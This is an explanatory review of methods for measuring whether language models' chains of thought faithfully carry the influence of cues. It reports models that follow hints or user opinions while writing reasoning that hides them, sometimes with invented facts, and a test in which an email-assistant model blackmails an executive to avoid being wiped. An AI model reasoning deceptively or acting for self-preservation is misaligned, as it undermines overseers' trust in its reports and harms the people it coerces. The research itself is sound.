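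Each convention corresponds to a change a developer could make. Deleting the remark after the model has reasoned, but before it answers, would lower B from 0.50 to 0.30, leaving half of the original effect, produced by the reasoning alone. Letting the model reason without the remark and adding it only for the final answer would lower B from 0.50 to 0.20, removing three quarters of the effect. In log-odds, the two conventions happen to attribute similar shares of the effect to the reasoning for these numbers, 61% and 63%.

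### Swapping whole questions

In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) used mediation analysis to study whether models' answers depend on their reasoning, the first study to do so as far as they knew. They changed the question itself instead of adding a cue, for example by turning "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" into a question about Neptune. GPT-4 wrote the altered questions, and the researchers removed poor ones by hand. The indirect effect was the loss of accuracy when they kept the original question but swapped in reasoning about the altered one. The direct effect was the loss when they altered the question but kept the original reasoning.

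These are the effects, in percentage points of accuracy, for two models using reasoning they had written themselves:

| Task | ChatGPT, indirect | ChatGPT, direct | GPT-4, indirect | GPT-4, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 15.3 | 9.1 | 40.0 | 22.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 56.3 | 1.0 | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| Causal understanding | 21.1 | 27.4 | 29.1 | 48.0 |

On mathematics, ChatGPT depended almost entirely on the reasoning, while GPT-4 depended more on the question. When given wrong steps, GPT-4 often judged them incorrect and wrote correct ones. This lowers its indirect effect, but catching a mistake by rereading the question is desirable. A large direct effect is therefore worrying if it comes from a misleading cue, but much less so if it comes from the question.

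Paul and colleagues also tested twelve models with reasoning chains written by GPT-4. On mathematics, Llama-2-7B had an indirect effect of 27.5 points and a direct effect of 8.5. Its chat version, which was trained on human feedback, had an indirect effect of 1.4 and a direct effect of 36.7. The researchers suggest that such training may discourage faithful reasoning. But Stable Vicuna-13B, also in their human-feedback group, did not fit this pattern. Its indirect effect on the same problems was 45.1 and its direct effect was 2.4.

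### Cues that the reasoning never mentions

Zaman and Srivastava applied mediation analysis to the three cues from their disclosure test: the professor's opinion, the metadata tag and the black squares. They tested gemma-3-4b, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3-8B on OpenbookQA, StrategyQA and ARC-Easy, and the larger Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-3-32B on only the first two datasets. They used only chains that contained no words related to the cue, and measured the probability of the suggested option. They computed the natural direct and indirect effects defined above, which leave out the interaction.

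When the cue was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect differed significantly from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, so the silent chains affected the answers. Neither effect was consistently larger. The direct effect was larger for gemma on OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy, and the indirect effect was larger for Llama-3-8B on StrategyQA and OpenbookQA.

The other cues gave clearer patterns. The direct effect was generally larger for the metadata tag, and the indirect effect was generally larger for the black squares. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that the tag reveals the answer, so the model doesn't need to reason to reach it, while the squares work more subtly. This is plausible, but a larger proportion of a small total effect can still be small. On ARC-Easy, the black squares changed very few of gemma's answers, while the tag changed nearly all of them.

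Among the larger models, Llama-3.3-70B had a non-zero indirect effect for all three cues on both sets of questions. Qwen-3-32B had a non-zero effect for the professor's opinion on StrategyQA. On OpenbookQA, its reasoning always included a word related to the professor, so there were no chains without such a word to test. For the metadata tag, its indirect effect was negative on both sets.

There are three reasons for caution about the positive results. One is that the suggested option was always one the model had not picked after its original chain. This selection made the option's probability after that chain low, so almost any other chain might raise it, including one that differs for reasons unrelated to the cue. A good control would be a chain that the model wrote after an irrelevant sentence of similar length.

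The chains may also state the answer. In the examples that Zaman and Srivastava print, nearly every chain ends with a sentence such as "the correct answer is (B) closed". If the transplanted text includes such a sentence, the model may just be copying the answer from it. Cutting the chain before its conclusion would show how much the argument itself contributes.

The most serious problem is redundancy. Suppose the probability of B is 0.10 with neither the remark nor the reasoning it prompted, and 0.90 with either or both. A model that had already settled on B because of the remark, and then wrote a persuasive argument for it, could produce these numbers. By the formula Zaman and Srivastava use, the reasoning accounts for 100% of the effect, because it raises the probability to 0.90 even without the remark. By the other convention it accounts for 0%, because the remark alone raises the probability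 to 0.90. Zaman and Srivastava conclude from the indirect effects that the silent chains are not purely rationalisations after the fact. These effects show that the chains can change an answer, but showing that the cued answer depended on them requires comparing p(x₁, c₁) with p(x₁, c₀).

Zaman and Srivastava also measured the combined probability of all the other options. Silent chains lowered it, sometimes by more than the direct route did, and they concluded that reasoning can work by suppressing alternatives. This adds less than it seems to, because if the option letters held all the probability, any gain for the suggested option would be an equal loss for the rest. The two measures can differ only because the model also gives some probability to tokens that are not options.

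### Reasoning that works against the cue

Negative effects arise when the two routes oppose each other. Pearl cites a birth-control pill suspected of causing blood clots. Pregnancy also causes clots, so the pill indirectly prevents some by preventing pregnancies. Its total effect could be close to zero even if its direct effect were dangerous.

Suppose that a metadata tag raises the probability of the tagged option from 0.10 to 0.40 when the model's original reasoning is held fixed. The reasoning that the model writes after seeing the tag lowers the probability by 0.08, whether or not the tag is present. The total effect is then 0.22, of which the direct effect (0.30) is 136% and the indirect effect (−0.08) is −36%. The direct effect exceeds 100% because the tag would have had more influence if the model had not changed its reasoning. These percentages become larger and less stable as the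 total effect approaches zero, so the four probabilities (with and without the tag, under each version of the reasoning) are more useful than the proportion mediated.

Qwen-3-32B's negative effects fit this pattern, and Zaman and Srivastava suggest that reasoning may be suppressive in such models. The suppression can't be very large, though, because the tagged option was never the model's original choice. Its probability therefore started below 50%, probably well below, and could not fall by more than that starting value.

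There is better evidence that reasoning often reduces a cue's total influence. Feng and colleagues compared how often six models switched to a suggested answer when they replied directly and when they reasoned first. These are the rates for an authority's suggestion on objective questions that the model had originally answered correctly:

| Model | Direct answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 83.9% | 20.7% |
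| GPT-3.5 | 77.3% | 44.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.7% | 18.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| o3-mini | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0% | 25.1% |

Reasoning lowered the rate in every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though all six models are now old. This compares models with and without a chain of thought, so it does not measure an indirect effect. For example, reasoning could halve a cue's total influence while most of the remaining influence still passed through the reasoning.

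Feng and colleagues also found that the reasoning tended to mask the remaining sycophancy. On objective questions, the most common pattern was a chain that supported another answer, or none, and then abruptly chose the suggested one. Some chains contained calculation errors or invented facts that led to the suggestion. On subjective questions, the chains mostly listed the suggested option's advantages and omitted its drawbacks. Sentence length, vocabulary, syntax and sentiment were about the same as in reasoning without the cue, so a reader would have little reason to be suspicious.

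The abrupt conclusions complicate mediation analysis. They appear inside the chain of thought, so an experimenter who transplants the whole chain would count their influence as indirect, even though the preceding argument doesn't lead to them. If the experimenter cut the chain just before the conclusion, the same influence would count as direct.

### Measuring the flow of information

Mediation analysis needs a known cue to add and remove. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, propose measures that work on any prompt. Writing P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer, they require three properties of faithful reasoning:

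- Sufficiency: the chain is enough to predict the answer, so the uncertainty H(A | C) is low.
- Completeness: once the chain is known, the prompt gives almost no further information about the answer, so I(P; A | C) is close to zero.
- Necessity: changing the chain changes the answer.

To measure sufficiency, they give the chain to a separate model and calculate its uncertainty about the answer. For completeness and necessity, they use masks that stop the answer's tokens from drawing on the prompt or on the chain. They then calculate how far the answer's probabilities move, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

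KL-DE = D( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C) )

KL-Nec = D( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P) )

A low KL-DE means blocking the prompt makes little difference, which is a sign of completeness. A high KL-Nec means blocking the chain makes a large difference, which is a sign of necessity.

The gradient versions use g_t, the size of the gradient of the answer's loss (a score of how improbable the answer is) with respect to token *t*:

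Grad-DE = Σ_{t in P} g_t / Σ_t g_t

Grad-Nec = Σ_{t in C} g_t / Σ_t g_t

The sums in the denominators run over all the tokens in the prompt, chain and answer.

To check the measures, Jia and colleagues gave hard science questions to Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, with and without a hint, and kept the cases where the hint changed the answer. Four language models judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint's influence. Qwen3-8B did so in 89.4% of cases and the DeepSeek model in 54.3%. The sufficiency measure and both gradient measures also ranked Qwen3-8B higher, but KL-Nec ranked the DeepSeek model higher, by a clear and statistically significant margin.

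Jia and colleagues conclude that KL-Nec is unreliable on its own. But the result may also reflect a real difference between disclosure and necessity. A model that writes "the professor suggests B, so I will choose B" could probably choose B from the prompt alone, so blocking its chain of thought would change little. That model would correctly score high on disclosure and low on necessity.

The validation is also weaker than the significance tests suggest. The tests show that the two models differ on each measure, but not that the measure tracks disclosure. With only two models to rank, a measure unrelated to disclosure would have an even chance of ranking them correctly.

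KL-DE has a different problem when the model is almost certain of its answer. Suppose there are two options, and blocking the prompt reverses their probabilities. The divergence is 4.5 if the model was 99% sure and 9.2 if it was 99.99% sure, although the answer flips in both cases and the original answer's probability falls by nearly the same amount. In a model that Jia and colleagues had trained to repair code, KL-DE varied irregularly with the model's certainty, so they rely mainly on the gradient measures.

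Grad-Nec measures how much the model depends on the whole chain, including content unrelated to any cue. It therefore differs from the share that mediation analysis tries to estimate, even though it lies between 0 and 1 like a share. It sums magnitudes and ignores signs, so it cannot show reasoning that works against a cue. It also tends to grow with the length of the chain. If every token had the same gradient, an 1,800-token chain after a 200-token prompt would score about 90%.

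Jia and colleagues use another measure that concerns the cue itself. They trained the small model Gemma3-1B on arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. Afterwards they changed the guessed number, either in the prompt or in the chain, and compared the resulting shifts in the answer:

( |KL_chain| − |KL_prompt| ) / ( |KL_chain| + |KL_prompt| )

The measure is 1 if only the number in the chain of thought affects the answer and −1 if only the number in the prompt does. It became increasingly negative during ordinary reinforcement learning, which taught the model to use the guess mostly without mentioning it. Three training methods that weaken the direct route from prompt to answer kept the measure near or above zero. It is more informative than Grad-Nec for this kind of experiment, but it requires a cue that an experimenter can find and edit in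 both the prompt and the chain of thought.

### Can a mediated influence stay hidden?

A large indirect effect means that the written reasoning helped to produce the answer, but that reasoning can still be unfaithful. One of Zaman and Srivastava's examples is a question about what kind of electrical path a computer needs. Without a cue, the model wrote that the path must be complete and answered "closed". With a metadata tag pointing to "open", it wrote that electricity needs an unobstructed path and that the path must therefore be open, without ever mentioning the tag.

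If that argument affected the answer, the chain correctly shows a step the answer depended on, but not why the model interpreted the question that way. Someone reading the chain could find the mistake in the physics but would find no evidence of whether the tag had influenced the model.

Looking for bad arguments is also an unreliable way to detect cues. In another example, the model first claimed that the elements to the right of the zigzag line in the periodic table are metals. After the black squares marked a different option, it correctly wrote that they are nonmetals and got the question right. The cue seems to have improved the reasoning, but the written chain again did not mention it.

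*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* shows most clearly that influence can pass through the written reasoning without the model disclosing it. The experimenters inserted text into the models' reasoning and left the prompt unchanged, so the whole effect passed through the reasoning by design. Most models seldom acknowledged the inserted text.

How often a model mentions a cue can also change while the cue's influence stays about the same. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with a method in which only the tokens of the written reasoning contribute directly to weight updates. When they later inserted wrong hints, the model followed them about as often as a model with ordinary training did. But by a lenient measure, it mentioned the hint in about 90% of the cases where it followed one, whereas mentions became rarer during ordinary training.

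So measuring an indirect effect cannot replace testing whether the reasoning mentions the cue. It also does not show where in the chain the cue began to influence the reasoning. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a cue acts as a subtle bias that builds up mostly without being mentioned, and that only an intervention on individual sentences could detect.

### Reasoning in the wrong prompt

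Two of the four combinations in mediation analysis would seldom occur naturally. When the prompt containing the remark is paired with a chain written without it, the chain may lack the response to the user that the model would normally have given. In the opposite pairing, the chain may mention a professor who isn't in the prompt. Zaman and Srivastava avoided this second problem by using only chains that don't mention the remark, but their results apply only to such chains.

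The model may respond differently to mismatched reasoning than to its own. GPT-4's corrections show that it can detect when the steps are wrong for the question, even if it cannot identify who wrote them. Paul and colleagues' results also varied with the source of the reasoning. On StrategyQA, ChatGPT's indirect effect was 15.3 points with its own chains and 2.6 with GPT-4's. On causal understanding it was 21.1 and 4.6, while on mathematics the source made almost no difference (56.3 and 57.8).

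An experimenter can check for this problem by calculating how probable the transplanted chain is after its new prompt. Many chains could plausibly follow either prompt, and pairing those with both is harmless. But if the model would almost never have written the chain after the new prompt, the model's answer may reflect the mismatch as well as the chain's argument. Jia and colleagues avoid mismatched text by using masks, but these may create an unusual internal state, as masking prompts may.

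How much this matters depends on the purpose of the estimate. Pearl defends natural effects by pointing to policies that disable a single route, such as forbidding employers to ask about an applicant's gender. A developer could likewise build a system that deletes users' opinions from the prompt after the model reasons but before it answers. That system would produce the mismatched pair on every question where a user gave an opinion, and the 0.30 in the table would be a direct prediction of how often the system would answer B.

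## Which steps of the reasoning carry the influence?

An indirect effect measures how much of the push towards "pull factors" (B) came through the chain of thought, but doesn't identify which sentences were responsible. To find those, an experimenter has to change one sentence at a time. The results depend heavily on what replaces the sentence and on what the experimenter does with the text after it.

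### One chain out of many

A chain of thought is one sample from a huge number of chains the model could have written. On one run the model might discuss jobs and safety, and on the next it might start from the word "distance" in the question. Suppose one chain contains the sentence "People move towards places with more jobs" and ends with answer B. That run alone can't show whether the sentence affected the answer, because the model might have answered B without it.

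Resampling deals with this by rerunning the model from a chosen point. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, keep all the text before a sentence *S* and let the model write the rest 100 times, so that it puts some sentence *T* where *S* had been. They do the same with *S* left in, and compare the answers:

importance(S) = D( p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A) )

A is the final answer when *S* stays, A′ is the final answer when the model writes *T* instead, and D is the KL divergence. The condition T ≉ S excludes runs where *T* means much the same as *S*, since we learn little from them about what happens without *S*.

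If 70% of runs end in B with the sentence about jobs and 40% without it, the sentence's importance is 0.19. If the percentages were reversed, its importance would be 0.18, so the measure shows the size of an effect but not its direction. For a cue, the plain difference of 30 points is more useful. With 100 runs of each kind, that difference has a standard error of about 7 points, so the method can easily miss small effects.

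Many earlier tests stop the chain and force an answer, which can give a very different result from letting the model continue. Bogdan and colleagues describe a model working out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Its early reasoning leads towards 20, but the correct answer is 19. At sentence 13, it decides to convert the number to decimal, and the proportion of runs that end correctly jumps. Forcing an answer at that point doesn't reveal the jump, because the model hasn't done the conversion yet. Across 20 chains, calculations had the largest effects when the experimenters forced an answer, whereas plans and changes of course had the largest effects when the model could continue.

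### Sentences that come back

A model may drop an idea at one point and write it again three sentences later. *Thought Branches*, a follow-up by much the same group, therefore measures a sentence's resilience, the number of times the experimenter has to resample before its content stays away. It also corrects the importance formula by using only runs in which the content never returns:

importance++(S) = D( p(A′ | T_j ≉ S for every later sentence j) ‖ p(A) )

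The correction changed the results of a test in which four models played an email assistant. The assistant learns that an executive is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair, and in some runs it blackmails him. Every kind of sentence looked about equally important under the original formula, but under the corrected one, sentences about survival had almost no effect (0.001 to 0.003) and plans had more. If blackmail occurred in about half of the runs, those values would correspond to a shift of two to four percentage points. The sentences about survival also disappeared after only one to four resamplings.

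*Thought Branches* suggests that the model's statements about survival were justifications added after the fact. The test shows that writing about survival made little difference, but the emails announcing the wipe stayed in the prompt throughout, so the threat itself may still have had an effect. The result for plans is also partly built into the test, because a run in which no plan to blackmail anyone ever appears will seldom end in blackmail, regardless of why the plan is missing.

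### Sentences the model would not have written

Experimenters often write the replacement sentence themselves. *Thought Branches* compared such edits with sentences that the model had produced when resampled at the same point. The inserted sentences were meant to discourage blackmail, for example by raising a doubt or an ethical concern. Handwritten sentences, sentences from other models and sentences from the same model's other chains all had small and unstable effects. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated blackmail. The model continued as if nothing had been inserted in 24.5% of cases with handwritten text and 11.4% with resampled text.

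Some of this difference may come from the sentences' content. A resampled sentence such as "However, that's speculative" refers to the plan the model has just proposed, while a handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could refer to anything. The pattern also did not hold on mathematics problems, where the model ignored resampled sentences more often than handwritten ones (32.3% against 9.2%). Even so, a small effect from an inserted sentence is weak evidence that the model's own sentences don't matter.

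### Following a hint sentence by sentence

*Thought Branches* used resampling to find where a hint enters the reasoning. The experimenters gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B each multiple-choice exam question 100 times with a hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and 100 times without. The hint always favoured a wrong answer. They kept 40 problems on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each problem, they picked one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

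They then cut that chain after its first sentence, pasted that sentence into a prompt without the hint, and let the model continue from there 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end. This differs from the mediation experiments in the previous section, where the model received a complete chain and only had to answer.

The more of the hinted chain the model received, the more often it gave the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it. Feng and colleagues, by contrast, found abrupt conclusions. The hint also seemed to make the model reconsider less often, since the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in chains written with the hint.

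*Thought Branches* calls this "nudged reasoning". At each point the model makes a small choice, such as which fact to recall or whether to go back and check, and the hint makes the choices that favour its answer slightly more likely. These small biases can add up. Suppose a chain involves 20 independent choices, and the model answers B if at least 13 of them favour B. If each choice has a 50% chance of favouring B, the model answers B 13% of the time. If the hint raises that chance to 60%, the model answers B 42% of the time. A reader would find nothing odd in any one choice, because the model would often have made it without the hint.

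The experiment fits this account but doesn't establish it. Every chain ended in the hinted answer, so the curve was bound to rise. Chains that reached the same wrong answer without a hint might produce similar curves, and comparing the two would show what the hint added. Even if the model's answer was fixed at B from the start, it could still write a justification that gradually persuades a second reader. A fixed answer could also explain why "Wait" appears less often, since the model would have less reason to stop and check.

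Lanham and colleagues found that cutting the reasoning short often left the answer to school science questions unchanged. This raises another objection, because later sentences that make no difference can hardly pass on a bias. But they averaged over many questions that their model could answer without reasoning, while *Thought Branches* selected questions on which the answer varied. Checking an answer can also be useful even if it changes the result only one time in twenty. When a truncation test leaves a cue in the prompt, the cue can still directly produce the answer it suggests. The transplant removes the cue, so it tests whether the reasoning text is enough by itself.

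### Reasons for and against an applicant

In the hint experiment, one known cue pushed towards one answer. *Thought Branches* also studied a decision with many competing reasons. Qwen3-8B read a résumé and decided whether to interview the applicant for a mid-level IT job. The experimenters used eight résumés on which the model's decisions varied, and changed only the name to suggest a Black or White man or woman.

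They generated 500 chains for each résumé and name, resampled each chain once from every sentence, and grouped sentences with similar meanings. The effect of a group C is the average change in the chance of a "yes" when the model writes one of its sentences:

effect(C) = average over sᵢ in C of [ P(yes | s₁…sᵢ) − P(yes | s₁…sᵢ₋₁) ]

These are some of the effects:

| Sentence | Change in the chance of an interview, in points |
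|---|---|
| "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" or a close variant | +1.2 to +7.5, on all eight résumés |
| "He's bilingual in English and Spanish" | −5.9, on one résumé |
| "So maybe he's too senior" | −2.7, on one résumé |
| "So maybe he's overqualified" | +1.0 to +1.3, on four résumés |
| "Okay, let's see" | −1.6, −1.2 and +2.0, on three résumés |

The sentence at the top probably helps because it states that the decision is only about an interview, not a job. "Okay, let's see" has no bearing on the applicant, so, judging by its values, effects of one or two points are probably within the noise.

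The positive figures for "overqualified" are surprising, because *Thought Branches* names overqualification as a common reason for a "no". They may be noise. But each effect is also measured from the point just before the sentence, when the model may already have noted that the applicant ran a department and the chance of a "yes" may have fallen. A hesitant "maybe" could then be milder than what the model would otherwise have written.

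Sentences that raised the chance of an interview were somewhat more common for the Black woman than for the White man, with a correlation of 0.25 between a sentence's effect and the difference in its frequency. In a separate regression, which sentences appeared in the chain accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect. The regression doesn't establish that this share is causal, because it used no resampling and because some sentences, such as "So maybe yes", nearly state the decision and would predict it even if they contributed nothing to it. The result was also significant for only five of the eight résumés.

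### Steps that seem to do nothing

Studies that score every step find that most have little effect. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, slightly change the numbers in a step, ask for an immediate answer, and record how far the probability of the model's original answer moves. They do this once with the preceding steps intact, which tests whether the step is necessary, and once with the numbers in those steps altered too, which tests whether it is sufficient:

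True-Thinking Score = ½ ( |effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered| )

Zhao and colleagues include the sufficiency test because a step that double-checks an earlier result may look useless while that result is intact. On competition mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter model's steps scored about 0.03 on average, and only 6.4% scored above 0.3. On an easier set of problems, more than 30% of the steps from Kimi-K2.6, a far larger model, scored 0.005 or less.

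Forcing an immediate answer probably makes early steps look less useful than they are. A step that sets up a calculation can't raise the probability of an answer the model is still far from reaching, and later steps did score higher on average. But one large model kept most of its accuracy when the lowest-scoring half of the steps were removed together. This is stronger evidence that many steps are unnecessary, because it doesn't rely on changing them one at a time.

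Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested sixteen models by deleting one sentence at a time and asking for the answer again. Necessity is the percentage of deletions that changed the answer:

| Model | Sentiment of film reviews | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8% | 4.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 91.3% |
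| o4-mini | 88.3% | 87.5% |

One paper describes the reasoning of most models as decorative and attributes the exceptions to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. But it classifies Grok-4's reasoning mode as lacking that training because of how it behaved, so the comparison between models with and without the training is circular.

The low figures may have a simpler explanation, which is that the review stayed in the prompt, so a model could always judge it afresh. Basu and Chakraborty reply that if a model had *k* separate routes to an answer, necessity could be at most 1/*k*, so GPT-5.4 would need at least 1,000 routes. But the inequality implies at most 1,000 routes, and with only two independent routes, deleting a single sentence would never change the answer.

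Some of the high figures are suspect too. When o4-mini saw a review and one sentence of its reasoning, it gave its original answer only 1.6% of the time, though guessing between "positive" and "negative" would match it about half the time. Replies with no readable answer are the most likely cause, and they would also inflate necessity. Basu and Chakraborty had already found and fixed an answer-reading error that put Claude Opus's necessity on another task at 73% instead of 3.5%.

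The paper's most interesting case has a similar problem. Kimi-K2.5 solved 96% of the mathematics problems with reasoning and 2% without, yet deleting a single sentence of the reasoning rarely changed its answer. The paper calls this "scaffolding", meaning that the reasoning helps but no particular step does. But without reasoning, Kimi also scored 3% on the reviews, again far below chance, so failures to give any answer may explain much of its apparent dependence on reasoning.

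There is cleaner evidence that a whole chain of reasoning can determine an answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested two versions of a model on ten problems that both had solved without any reasoning. When given another version's reasoning, which led to a wrong answer, one gave that wrong answer on all ten problems and the other on seven.

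### Harder tasks

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, argue that the influence of the reasoning depends on how hard the task is for the model. They took chains that had led to correct answers, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue. These are the percentages of cases in which the model ended with a wrong answer:

| Task | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
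|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Gemma followed errors more often on tasks where it was weaker. Its accuracy before any corruption was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9% on the three tasks. The kind of error does not explain this, because altered numbers misled Gemma in 3.9% of cases in school mathematics and 64.5% in harder multi-step arithmetic. Within the exam questions, which all had the same format, the rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in "global facts". DeepSeek's model, trained to reason at length, was much harder to mislead and followed the pattern less closely.

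The rate for the hard puzzles is probably too high, because automatic scoring marked some correct answers as wrong. In a random sample, human readers put Gemma's rate at 24% instead of 44%, still above the rates for exam questions (15%) and school mathematics (0%). A larger doubt is what the rate measures, because a model goes wrong only if it uses the corrupted step and fails to notice the mistake, and both are more likely on a hard problem. The experimenters also introduced the errors themselves, the models were small, and Jia and Mu kept only problems that the model had first solved.

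Zhao and colleagues found many low-scoring steps even on competition problems, so they doubt that difficulty makes reasoning more faithful. But their finding is compatible with the finding that it does, because a long chain on a hard problem can contain dozens of steps that make no difference and a few that decide the answer.

The studies also disagree about where the important steps are. Jia and Mu found that errors early in the chain did the most damage (33.5% of cases, against 22.5% for late ones), while Zhao and colleagues gave later steps higher scores. This difference is to be expected from their methods, because an early error can spread through more text if the model continues, but has little immediate effect if the model must answer at once.

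### Why the effects of steps do not add up

Suppose the model's argument for "pull factors" has two sentences that together raise the probability of B from 0.10 to 0.90. If the second follows from the first, and the model would never write it otherwise, then resampling from the first sentence removes both and lowers the probability by 0.80. Resampling from the second also lowers it by 0.80. Each sentence's share is then 100%, and the shares sum to 200%, because the first sentence's effect includes the effect it has by producing the second.

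If the sentences are instead independent arguments and either is enough to support the answer, each scores zero when removed, like the redundant cues earlier. The True-Thinking Score is designed to detect such steps, but its scores don't sum to the total either. The first sentence has nothing before it, so it scores the full 0.80. The second scores 0 with the first intact and 0.80 with it altered, for an average of 0.40, so the two scores add up to 150% of the total. If both sentences were needed, the first would score 0 and the second 0.40, adding up to 50% of the total.

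One way to avoid counting later steps twice is to leave the rest of the chain as it is. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, delete one part of the prompt or chain at a time and measure the log-probability of the same later text, without generating anything new. They then fit a sum:

log P(answer) ≈ γ + Σⱼ βⱼ · [part j is present]

This method takes much less computation than resampling, but it measures something narrower. A plan gets little credit if the calculation it led to is still in the text. The formula also has no interaction term, so two redundant arguments would each get a coefficient near zero. On school mathematics, deleting pairs of parts as well as single ones improved the rankings by less than 1%, but the formula could not have represented redundancy even with the extra data.

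In the résumé study, the sentence-by-sentence changes in the chance of a "yes" add up to the total change along any one chain. If the chance is 46% before the first sentence and 100% at the end, the changes sum to 54 points. But this method gives the first of two redundant arguments all the credit and the second none. It also explains only why this chain ended in "yes" when an average chain might not have. A cue in the prompt may have raised the chance to 46% before the model wrote anything, and the method doesn't assign that part of the cue's influence to any sentence.

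Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, obtain proportions that always sum to 100% by dividing up a different quantity. For a question *q*, reasoning steps A₁ to Aₙ and an answer Y, they add up how much information the earlier text gives about each step and about the answer:

D = Σᵢ I(Aᵢ; earlier steps | q) + I(Y; all steps | q)

They work out which earlier steps logically support each new one, and attribute part of D to those steps and the rest to other earlier text. Their measure of unfaithfulness is the proportion of D attributed to that other text. However, only the last term concerns the answer. In a chain of 50 steps, the other 50 terms describe how the steps depend on one another, so the proportions are mostly shares of that dependence, not of the answer's probability.

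## Can the shares be read from the model's internal computation?

Deleting sentences from a prompt or a chain of thought shows how the answer changes, but not what happens inside the model. Researchers who have a model's weights can also record its internal activity and change it. Ideally, this would show how much the user's remark and the model's knowledge of migration each moved the answer towards "pull factors" (B).

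Most language models are transformers, which turn each token into a long list of numbers and update that list in a series of layers. In each layer, attention moves information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a block of neurons then processes the information at each position. The model computes the probabilities of A, B, C and D from the list at the final position after the last layer.

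### Copying activity from one run to another

Activation patching applies the logic of mediation analysis to a component inside the model. For the user's remark, it works like this:

1. Run the model on the prompt without the remark (x₀) and record the probability of B, here 0.10.
2. Run it on the prompt with the remark (x₁), where B has 0.50, and save the activity of each component, such as one layer's output at one token.
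3. Run the first prompt again, but overwrite one component's activity with the saved version and let the model compute the rest.
4. Measure how far the probability of B moves.

effect of component h = P(B | x₀, with h copied from x₁) − P(B | x₀)

If B rises from 0.10 to 0.20, this component can reproduce a quarter of the remark's effect. The experimenter can also copy from the run without the remark into the run with it. If B then falls from 0.50 to 0.30, half of the effect depends on the component. Both figures can be correct, because the component may have a larger effect when the rest of the model has also processed the remark. The two prompts have to line up token by token, which is another reason to replace the remark with a neutral one instead of deleting it.

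### Swapping features

Copying a whole layer's output is crude, and single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the model's activity *r* as a combination of features:

a = σ(W_enc r + b_enc), r ≈ W_dec a + b_dec

Each number in *a* is the strength of one feature, and training keeps nearly all the numbers at zero for any given token. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts in which it is active. One feature might respond to mentions of Texas.

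In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein swapped features between a prompt containing only a school mathematics problem and one that put three worked examples before the problem. They patched the features at the last token of an early layer in two small, old models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, and measured the log-probability of the correct answer.

In the larger model, swapping in features from the prompt with examples made the correct answer more likely. In one setting, swapping in two features raised the answer's log-probability by more than 3.2, which multiplies its probability by about 25, though a very small probability would still be small. In the smaller model, the swap did not reliably help and often did harm.

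Chen and colleagues ranked the features by how much their activity differed between the prompts, but in the larger model, randomly chosen features often worked better than the top-ranked ones. They conclude that the useful information is spread over many moderately active features. If so, no short list of features could account for the effect.

A simpler explanation may be that the experiment used a separate autoencoder for each kind of prompt. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* that the features of two such autoencoders are not directly comparable. Feature 17 in one may have nothing to do with feature 17 in the other, in which case the ranking meant little. The models also wrote no reasoning of their own in this experiment, because all the reasoning was in the worked examples.

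### Features shared by reasoning and direct answers

Wang and colleagues used one autoencoder for both conditions. Five open models with up to 9 billion parameters answered questions from four data sets, once directly and once after writing a chain of thought. At each layer, the researchers listed the features active at the answer's position in both runs. They then removed these shared features and measured how far the answer's probability fell:

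ratio = fall after removing the shared features / fall after removing all the active features

The ratio averaged 0.91 when the model answered directly and 0.88 when it answered after reasoning. (For the second figure, the appendix describes the comparison set as the features active in the direct run. The main text describes it as those active after reasoning, which is more likely, since removing an inactive feature changes nothing.)

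This ratio measures how much of the whole feature set's effect comes from the shared features, not how much of the answer they account for. For Llama-3.1-8B on a set of logic questions, removing the shared features after reasoning lowered the answer's probability by 0.16, and removing the whole set lowered it by 0.20. The ratio is high even though neither removal had a large effect.

The ratio also doesn't measure how much the written reasoning contributed. Wang and colleagues kept only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning. If the model's answer was already fixed before it wrote the reasoning, many of the same features would probably be active in both runs, so the ratio could be high even if the text had no influence. Because the researchers added no cues to the prompts, the ratio also contains no information about a cue's share.

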